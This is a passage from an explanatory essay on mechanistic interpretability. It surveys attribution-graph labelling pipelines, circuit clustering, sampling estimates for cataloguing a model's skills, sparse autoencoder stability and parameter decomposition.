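On the new prompts, the feature was also active on "the" and "as", and it was most active just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

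The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the pipeline put 458 of them into eight supernodes, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". These groups had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had earlier labelled a graph for the same prompt with 21 features in five supernodes, which scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

To test whether the groups affect the model's answers, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for each of 49 states in turn and activated those for Texas instead. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 cases, compared with 38 when they used the hand-made groups for Texas and none with random features. They then tried every pair of states and three other kinds of question. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer. The last column is for features chosen only for their influence in the graph, with the same total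 influence as the labelled groups.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case rates, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the comparison features, so the large differences are still good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary collections of features.

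All four kinds of question require the model to recall one fact and use it to look up another. The pipeline also names every group after a word in the prompts. That works for a chain of facts such as Dallas, Texas, Austin, but a step like carrying a digit would be hard to name this way.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by their causes and effects instead. They use the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method would also work with dictionary features. For each neuron and prompt, they compute an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists. One gives the contribution of each input token to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each likely next token. Let a be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and c the similarity between their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity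 of the neurons on that prompt is then:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both numbers are high. Two neurons that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but promote mostly different outputs (c = 0.1) get 0.18, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes the outputs that the other suppresses, the similarity is zero. Arora and colleagues often saw such opposed pairs respond to the same words, and a group containing both would have a muddled effect on the output.

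One method averages the similarity between each pair of neurons over all the prompts where both appear, sorts the neurons into clusters, and has language models describe each cluster. This merges graphs to some extent, since one cluster can cover a whole set of prompts. For questions about state capitals, the method produced 64 clusters. Setting the one labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed the answer to a question about Dallas from "Austin" to "Texas".

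Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. They traced about 150 rewordings of it and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. Without intervention, 28% of the answers to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised the share to 88%, and doubling the activity of a cluster that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Nobody had to guess in advance that these words mattered. But they chose the number of clusters by hand in both studies, so the method doesn't determine how many entries a catalogue should have.

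*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes the simplest pipeline. The language model GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature, based on the tokens it promotes and five texts that activate it. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the features into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

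Patel and colleagues tried it on 100 questions that asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given place. In 97 graphs, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the remaining one the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. This is evidence for the two-step procedure across many places, not just Dallas. However, the questions were worded almost identically, and the researchers knew which step to look for.

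The pipeline did much worse on addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums and got 1,885 groups, of which only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for surface tokens, such as "digit 4", and another 29% for outputting some number. Yet the groups did well on a standard check in which a language model reads a group's description and tries to pick the group's feature from a list of ten. The model chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A group of features for the digit 4 passes this check easily because its members belong together, but it doesn't explain how the model adds. The developers of an automatic catalogue could therefore see high scores and not realise that it contained almost no procedures.

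One likely reason for the failure is that the pipeline uses so few examples of each feature. Ameisen and colleagues identified the "_6 + _9" feature in Haiku by plotting its activity on 10,000 sums, and five example texts for that feature might look like unrelated numbers. The pipeline also instructs GPT-5 mini to leave most grammatical features out of the groups, which makes the graphs easier to read but may remove some procedures. For example, the features that helped Gemma-2-2B continue the MIT License with the right verb form were grammatical, so the instructions could have excluded them.

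### A search through Wikipedia

Automatic labelling lets researchers search for skills without choosing a task. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated each graph for properties such as hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for review and found two interesting.

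One graph was for the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have planned to name a river. The features could also be active just because "North Fork" is usually part of a river's name. Hanna and Ameisen's test for planning could help decide between these explanations.

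The other passage ended just before the category of an Academy Award. Its graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other film categories, which suggests that the model was promoting several possible answers at once.

Two interesting graphs out of a thousand is a small yield, but the search didn't require anyone to suspect a mechanism in advance. It still depended on the researchers' expectations, because most of the rating criteria described mechanisms that earlier studies had found, although one covered anything else. Patel and colleagues also kept only words that the model predicted correctly and with at most 80% confidence, and they excluded articles and other function words. This last filter would have removed the choice between "a" and "an", where Hanna and Ameisen found their clearest evidence of planning.

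This search produces 1,000 separate descriptions. To turn them into a catalogue, someone has to work out which ones describe the same skill.

### Does one task have one circuit?

Merging would be easy if a model used the same circuit every time it did the same task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* using indirect object identification, a task that interpretability researchers have studied for years. Given "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Kelly".

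Their circuits explain why each attention head attended where it did. They split what the head reads into *signals*, each of which is the contribution of one earlier component along one direction. To find the signals that mattered, they removed the most important ones one at a time until the head stopped attending to the token. They then traced the attention heads that had sent those signals in the same way. This gives a set of edges for each prompt, and they measured how much two circuits differ with the Jaccard distance:

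distance = 1 − (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

Two circuits of 150 edges that share 100 of them have 200 different edges in total, so the distance between them is 0.5.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or the second of the two names. The wording of the sentence made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, the circuits formed more clusters, which depended on the wording instead.

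The signals' labels suggest that when the answer is the second name, as with Kelly, four heads in GPT-2 mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head uses this mark to find it. When the answer is the first name, the mark would point to the wrong person, and the same later head appears to rely on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their labels fit, so the details are tentative.

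In a catalogue, "works out who received the object" could therefore be one skill with at least two procedures. Merging all the GPT-2 circuits by keeping every edge would produce a circuit that the model doesn't use on any prompt. Keeping only the edges they all share would lose the signals that pick out the right name. Franco and colleagues instead represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. A catalogue entry could contain one such circuit for each cluster and the kind of prompt it applies to.

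It isn't always obvious how many clusters to keep. Franco and colleagues also tested mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names, then by language within each order. A catalogue could record this as one entry, two (one per name order), or up to eight (one per order in each language). The distances between languages look meaningful, since circuits were more alike for languages with similar syntax (r = 0.83) or a closer common origin (r = 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

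Across these languages, the model mostly used the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had earlier reported that models reuse circuit components across different tasks. So a list of the attention heads involved can't identify a skill, because the same heads may take part in several skills and receive different signals in each.

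### What the graphs have in common

Perhaps the skill is the part that many graphs share, and the rest is detail. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, though they studied concepts rather than skills. They trained probes to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in a model's activations, then built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next word. They describe the result as many circuits with one core, because the graphs differed from prompt to prompt but the features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

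Some features in the core seem to reflect the datasets more than the concepts. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none that required only recall. It was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it detects a form of question that was common in the reasoning dataset. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Merging graphs by keeping only what they share could therefore preserve the topic or format of the prompts and lose the skill.

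Palit and colleagues also found a kind of computation that ordinary attribution graphs leave out. A model may detect that a passage quotes toxic language and still continue with a neutral word, such as "removed". When they deleted the features that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's score fell by more than half, but the next word never changed. Deleting the features that appeared only in the graph for the next word changed that word every time and hardly moved the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. A catalogue made only from graphs of next words could therefore miss much of what a model detects when it doesn't affect the next word.

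### Comparing graphs by their shape

Another way to compare graphs is to ignore the labels and look only at the pattern of connections. Biologists developed a method for this, called *motif analysis*, to study networks of genes. It counts every small pattern, usually of three nodes, and compares the count with random networks in which each node has the same number of connections:

z = (count − average count in random networks) / standard deviation

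If a graph contained 500 copies of a pattern, and the random versions averaged 300 with a standard deviation of 20, z would be 10, meaning the pattern was far more common than chance could explain.

One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. The two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Haiku's graph are an example.

Counting motifs takes little compute and doesn't depend on labels, so it could help researchers screen thousands of graphs for unusual ones. Motif counts are less promising for sorting graphs by skill. Feedforward loops seem to be unusually common in attribution graphs whatever the task, and no graph can contain a closed loop, because influence only runs forward through the layers. The graphs for recalling a capital and for refusing a dangerous request could have very similar counts, even though the model does quite different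 things.

### How many graphs would a rare skill need?

Suppose the labelling and merging worked perfectly. The catalogue could still only include skills that the model used on the sampled prompts. If the model uses a skill in a fraction p of all prompts, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen graphs is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an illustration, take a skill that the model uses in one prompt in 100,000:

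| Graphs | Chance of including the skill |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A search as large as the one through Wikipedia would almost certainly miss this skill. Reading 300,000 graphs by hand would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 working years. With Patel and colleagues' pipeline, the labels would cost between $15,000 and $180,000, depending on the size of the graphs. Computing the graphs would cost extra, especially for a large model, but a big company could easily afford the labelling.

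However, one graph isn't enough to show that a procedure holds across prompts. Researchers would need about 1.6 million graphs for a 95% chance of at least ten examples of the skill. They would also have to notice it. If a language model again selected one graph in a hundred for review, people would have to read 3,000 of the 300,000 graphs, and the one with the rare skill might not be among them.

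The calculation also assumes one graph per prompt, although each graph explains only one output token. One graph may be enough when the model names the capital of Texas, but a program that exploits a security flaw can run to thousands of tokens. Tracing a few of those tokens might show how the model closes a bracket or names a variable, but not how it found the flaw.

### Estimating what the sample missed

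After labelling a sample, researchers would want to know how much is still missing. Statisticians have a method for this kind of problem, the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in an area belong to species they haven't yet seen. For skills, suppose that each graph shows one skill, and let N₁ be the number of skills that appear in exactly one of n graphs. Then:

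chance that the next graph shows a new skill ≈ N₁ / n

If 80 skills appear exactly once in 1,000 graphs, about 8% of further graphs should show a skill that isn't in the catalogue yet.

If the model uses a skill in a fraction p of prompts, the chance that the skill appears exactly once in n graphs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all skills gives the expected value of N₁, the number of skills seen once. Dividing by n leaves a sum of terms p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, each of which is the chance that a skill is absent from n − 1 graphs and then appears in the next one. N₁/n therefore estimates the rate at which further graphs will reveal new skills.

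The estimate depends on the annotator labelling graphs consistently. If every graph got its own label, each skill would appear once and the estimate would be 100% however many graphs the researchers traced, whereas labelling every graph "predicts text" would bring it to zero. Researchers would first have to settle questions like whether GPT-2's two ways of finding the recipient count as one entry or two.

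Many skills can be missing even when the estimate is low, because it measures the missing skills' share of use, not their number. An estimate of 1% could stand for 100 missing skills that the model uses in one prompt in 10,000 each, or for 1,000 that it uses in one prompt in 100,000 each. A dangerous skill can matter a great deal even if the model hardly ever uses it.

The most serious limitation is that the estimate covers only the kind of prompt in the sample. If no Wikipedia passage leads a model to write an exploit, then p is zero for that skill, and the skill adds nothing to N₁. With enough passages, the estimate could fall almost to zero even if the model writes exploits very well. Sampling from users' real conversations would cover more skills but would still miss any that nobody has yet asked the model to use.

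### Choosing prompts on purpose

Researchers need fewer graphs if they sample prompts from a domain where the skill is more common. Suppose the model uses the rare skill only in software security, which makes up one prompt in 1,000. The model then uses the skill in one in 100 software security prompts, so about 300 graphs of those prompts give a 95% chance of including it, compared with 300,000 graphs of prompts from all domains.

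Sampling a domain requires someone to suspect that the domain matters, which is easier than suspecting that the model has a particular skill. A team could sample security work without guessing that a model can combine partial exploits into a complete attack. But the team would have to repeat this for every domain that might matter, and a skill that combines knowledge from two domains might not appear in a sample from either.

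Researchers could also use the dictionary itself to choose texts, by taking each feature in turn, finding a text that activates it, and tracing that text. They wouldn't have to suspect a particular skill beforehand, and rare features would get as much attention as common ones. At one graph per feature and 5 cents per graph, the labels alone would cost about $1.5 million for the 30 million features of Haiku's largest CLT. Even then, the sample could miss a skill that combines common features in an unusual way. It would also give poor coverage of inputs like the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro, where error terms took the place of most features.

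Targeted prompts are most useful once someone knows that a behaviour exists. Arora and colleagues could trace 150 versions of the medication prompt because an earlier automated search had found that it sometimes led Llama to give harmful advice. Their graphs then helped explain this known problem by revealing the influence of "pills" and "ridiculous", which wouldn't have been clear from the harmful answers alone.

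## Is there one correct list of a model's skills?

To estimate how many skills a catalogue lacks, researchers have to count skills consistently, but so far they have relied on judgement. Arora and colleagues chose their number of clusters by hand, and the two families of circuits that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 could count as one entry or two. If skills come in natural units, one of these counts is right, and better methods should converge on it. If they don't, two careful teams could produce different catalogues of the same model without either making a mistake.

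### Skills as indivisible units

The best theoretical case for natural units comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as developers make it larger, following a power law, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. Their answer is that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. The hypothesis has three parts:

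1. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

Let k be a quantum's rank, starting from the most used. The third part means that a randomly chosen prediction needs quantum k with probability:

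pₖ = c / k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and its loss is b if the model lacks that quantum and a smaller number, a, if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of:

L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a)(c/α) / n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size. The loss minus a therefore falls as a power law in size, as researchers observe. Each new quantum causes a small jump, but there are so many jumps that the average looks smooth.

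Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. They trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits of a string contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as predicted. But the researchers built discrete skills into the data, so the experiment doesn't show that language has them.

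The evidence from language is mixed. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. They concede that learning could instead be gradual, and describe discreteness as probably their riskiest assumption.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the list would be extremely long. Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083 for the Pythia models. With that value, the formula implies that a catalogue of the thousand most used quanta would cover about 46% of use, and a catalogue of the million most used would still cover only about 70%.

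### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta of a real model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence. For each token they computed the gradient, which specifies how the loss on that token would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. If the model uses the same weights for two predictions, the two gradients should point in similar directions. With the gradients g₁ and g₂ scaled to length 1, the similarity is:

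similarity = 1 − arccos(g₁ · g₂) / π

This is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into groups, 400 in the main example.

Many of the groups made sense. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually made for the same reason. One group was closer to what we would call a skill, because its examples all continued a number sequence, even though the next number varied. The method has two advantages over a dictionary. It works with the model's own weights instead of a network trained to imitate them, and it doesn't require anyone to name the skills beforehand.

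However, researchers have to choose how many groups the clustering algorithm makes. Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers because they had no way of knowing the right one, so the method can't show that there is a right number. The algorithm also puts each token in a single group, even though most predictions seem to need several quanta. And the groups only provide examples of a skill, not the procedure behind it.

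They did test one prediction about the groups. If group sizes reflect how often the model uses each quantum, a logarithmic plot of size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the hypothesis but only weakly supports it. They describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes that skills are discrete, so its disagreement with Michaud and colleagues about how fast models learn them doesn't help to decide whether that assumption is right. It reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues had assumed that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* argues that this makes sense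 only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the common training algorithms.

### Features that split and features with holes

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a more direct test of whether features are natural units. If they were, a larger dictionary should keep the entries of a smaller one and add those that were missing. Instead, it often replaces a general entry with several specific ones, as when the "bank" feature became two. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

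Splitting does limited damage, because a researcher who notices it can group the pieces again. *Feature absorption* is worse. The general feature remains, but it doesn't activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

The sparsity penalty favours absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, mention a "math" feature that is silent on texts where an "algebra" feature is active. To see why this happens, suppose that every text about maths adds a vector m to the model's activations, and that texts about algebra also add a vector v. Let m and v be perpendicular, each with a length of 1. Two dictionaries could both rebuild these activations:

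| Dictionary | Active features on an algebra text | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Features m and v | m with strength 1, v with strength 1 | 2 |
| Features m and (m + v)/√2 | (m + v)/√2 with strength √2 | about 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Designs that limit the number of active features also favour it, because it uses one active feature where the first uses two. In the second dictionary, m means "maths other than algebra", but a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might well label it "maths".

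Tian and colleagues measured how often features fail to activate on texts they should respond to. They had a language model write texts similar to several that activate a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. In a dictionary of about a million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the new texts that failed to activate the features were nearly as close a match as real texts that did.

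So most of the clearly interpretable features in this sample passed. But Tian and colleagues could test only features that were fairly common and still active on short excerpts, which excluded 79% of features in the largest dictionaries. Average performance also fell as dictionaries got larger. More training data may not help, since Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that it didn't reliably reduce absorption.

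Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a dictionary contains even the most basic output skills. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be less general in larger cross-layer transcoders.

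The narrower features may well be meaningful. The model might use different computations to produce "during" before "the war" and before "pregnancy", and a catalogue of procedures might need to separate them. But this dictionary has no single entry for the ability to produce "during". A smaller dictionary might have broader features, closer to a single entry, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

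### The same data with a different random start

An SAE's training starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the learned features depend on those weights. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features from different starting weights on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired features across the dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by input direction and matching by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

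Even with nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who had trained only one of the other dictionaries might never have seen it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

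Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. The average feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so these figures don't show that methods had improved since 2025. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only output directions, which makes a match easier.

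Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In a basic SAE that penalises the sum of the feature strengths, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but its reconstructions were less accurate. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, though this levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

The stable features seem to reflect something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which can't have learned any skills, stable features mostly disappeared, but many of the remaining features still scored high for interpretability. It is therefore useful to check whether a feature reappears in a second dictionary, even if it already has a plausible label.

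A team's dictionary could do well on the usual tests of reconstruction and still share few of its entries with another team's. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

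### Agreement on the region but not on the entries

Gerasimov and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of unstable features. These features are mostly rare and tend to respond to punctuation, fragments of words and the like. Deleting them did much less harm to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Although the individual features don't recur across dictionaries, the space they span does. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable features accounted for another dictionary's unstable features almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did.

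Hues form a circle, and people with normal colour vision can agree on the circle without agreeing on how many colours it contains or where blue ends and green begins. If a model represents something as a similar circle, two dictionaries can cover the plane containing it with different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The SAEs also found the right plane but divided it differently, so a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another dictionary.

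It isn't clear how many of GPT-2's unstable features arise this way, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all of them do. The space also has an effective dimension about 60% that of the model's full space, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't much narrow down what the feature could be.

A reproducible space is somewhat useful for a catalogue, but people can't look up a skill in a space of several hundred dimensions. The evidence that unstable features matter little also comes from averages over ordinary text, which a rare but dangerous skill would barely change.

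Choosing features for their stability makes it easier for two teams to arrive at the same list. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones most likely to recur as the starting point for a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary rebuilt activations about as accurately as an ordinary one. But some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions carry useful information too.

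### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Two teams that agree on the features and the skill could still disagree about the procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual standards for a good explanation leave only one candidate. It uses networks small enough that a huge number of possibilities can be checked.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

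Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in a tiny network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logical operations that fitted the neurons' activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with each other.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching the network for places that behaved like the steps of each. A match counted only if changing a step in the procedure had the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in Haiku was the same kind of test. They found perfect matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

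Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after about four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results how many explanations they would have.

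Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models. Counting every circuit that works on its own is also a problem, because several such circuits may all be active when the network runs normally. The best description might then be that the network computes the answer several times over. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require a researcher to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

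In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for common ones, which could easily have led a researcher to conclude that the model has a separate procedure for rare tokens.

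Further tests gave no reliable evidence of that. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The tests correctly identified these as two procedures.

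This is encouraging for a catalogue because it offers a way to merge entries that only look different. A team could test each of two circuits on the other's prompts and keep separate entries only if performance drops. The same test could help decide whether GPT-2's two families of circuits for finding the recipient of an object are two procedures or one. But Makou and colleagues studied connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they can't rule out differences between the features inside those components. They ran the full set of tests only on copying, with a smaller check on subject–verb agreement.

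### A map at several scales

A defender of catalogues can reply that more than one list can be correct, just as a road atlas and a hiking map divide France differently and are both accurate. "Maths", "algebra" and "solving quadratic equations" could all be correct entries at different levels. Paulo and Belrose favour a similar view, in which researchers look for useful categories and divide them further as needed. Michaud and colleagues also think it might be better to arrange quanta in a hierarchy, where some depend on others.

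Ameisen and colleagues expect that a good dictionary will need features at several levels of generality. The *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, may help. It has to rebuild each activation with a small group of its features, then with larger groups that contain the first. The small group has room for few specific features, so it should keep the general ones, while the larger groups add detail.

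Nesting may also make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, an SAE that has to reconstruct its input well whether it uses only its few strongest features or many. About 72% of its features were stable, compared with 52% for the standard version with the same number of active features, though it was slightly less accurate.

A hierarchy handles splitting well, because "river bank" can go beneath "bank". It helps less when two dictionaries divide the same plane differently, since neither set of features fits inside the other. Both divisions can be right, so the teams would need a convention, as geographers do for where Europe ends. A hierarchy doesn't help at all when two dictionaries describe incompatible procedures, because a chess model that works out its moves can't also be one that only matches positions against old games.

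Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic answer, judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Two teams could then compare predictions instead of entries. If their catalogues lead to the same predictions about which new prompts a model will handle, it matters little that one has an entry for "algebra" and the other has three. This would relax the requirement that careful teams produce roughly the same entries, but the entries would still have to predict what the model can do.

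A catalogue of skills can be complete only for a stated purpose and level of detail. A coarse list is easy to complete but not very informative. For example, the entry "writes computer code" covers writing exploits, but Anthropic couldn't have used it to predict that Mythos Preview would be able to write them. A much more detailed list might still leave out much of what the model does, even with a million entries.

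Listing a model's skills is more manageable when the list has a fixed purpose. A security team could try to list every skill that helps an attacker, including skills as narrow as finding one kind of flaw. But the team would have to decide in advance which kinds of skill help an attacker, and a list that was complete by that standard could still omit a dangerous skill in chemistry.

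## Would neurons or pieces of the weights be better units than dictionary features?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features, but the model has only one set of weights. The weights also carry out the model's skills, while dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of that work on particular prompts. Some researchers therefore think a catalogue should list pieces of the weights. Others would return to neurons, which exist before anyone trains a dictionary. Both groups have found better parts to catalogue since 2025, but neither has yet produced a list of skills.

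### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition rewrites a trained model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes a model's mechanisms in its weights, it is natural to look for them there.

The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors, u and v. Multiplying an activation vector x by this matrix gives:

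(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

So the piece measures how far x points along v, and writes that amount in the direction u. A full weight matrix W is a sum of such pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

There are endless ways to write the same matrix as a sum, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. Researchers look for a sum in which the model needs only a few pieces on any one input, because they assume that a model doesn't use all its mechanisms at once. When it completes a line of code, for example, it probably doesn't need the mechanisms it uses to rhyme.

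Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, in 2025. Each piece was as large as the whole model, so a thousand pieces took a thousand times the model's memory. On each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each piece mattered, kept the k most important, and trained these to reproduce the model's output. It also trained all the pieces to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that gradients are often a poor measure of which pieces matter, and that researchers usually can't know the right k in advance.

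Their own *stochastic* method uses rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents because one mechanism may need several. It replaces k with a test of whether the model can do without each subcomponent:

1. A small network predicts the subcomponent's *causal importance* g on the current input, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it).
2. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1.
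3. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions so that the altered model gives the same output as the original, while keeping the importances low.

If r is a random number between 0 and 1, the multiplier is:

m = g + (1 − g)r

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Apart from an auxiliary term that tests one layer at a time, the loss is:

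loss = (squared difference between the sum of the pieces and W) + β × (difference in output) + λ × (sum of gᵖ)

Here β, λ and p are positive constants.

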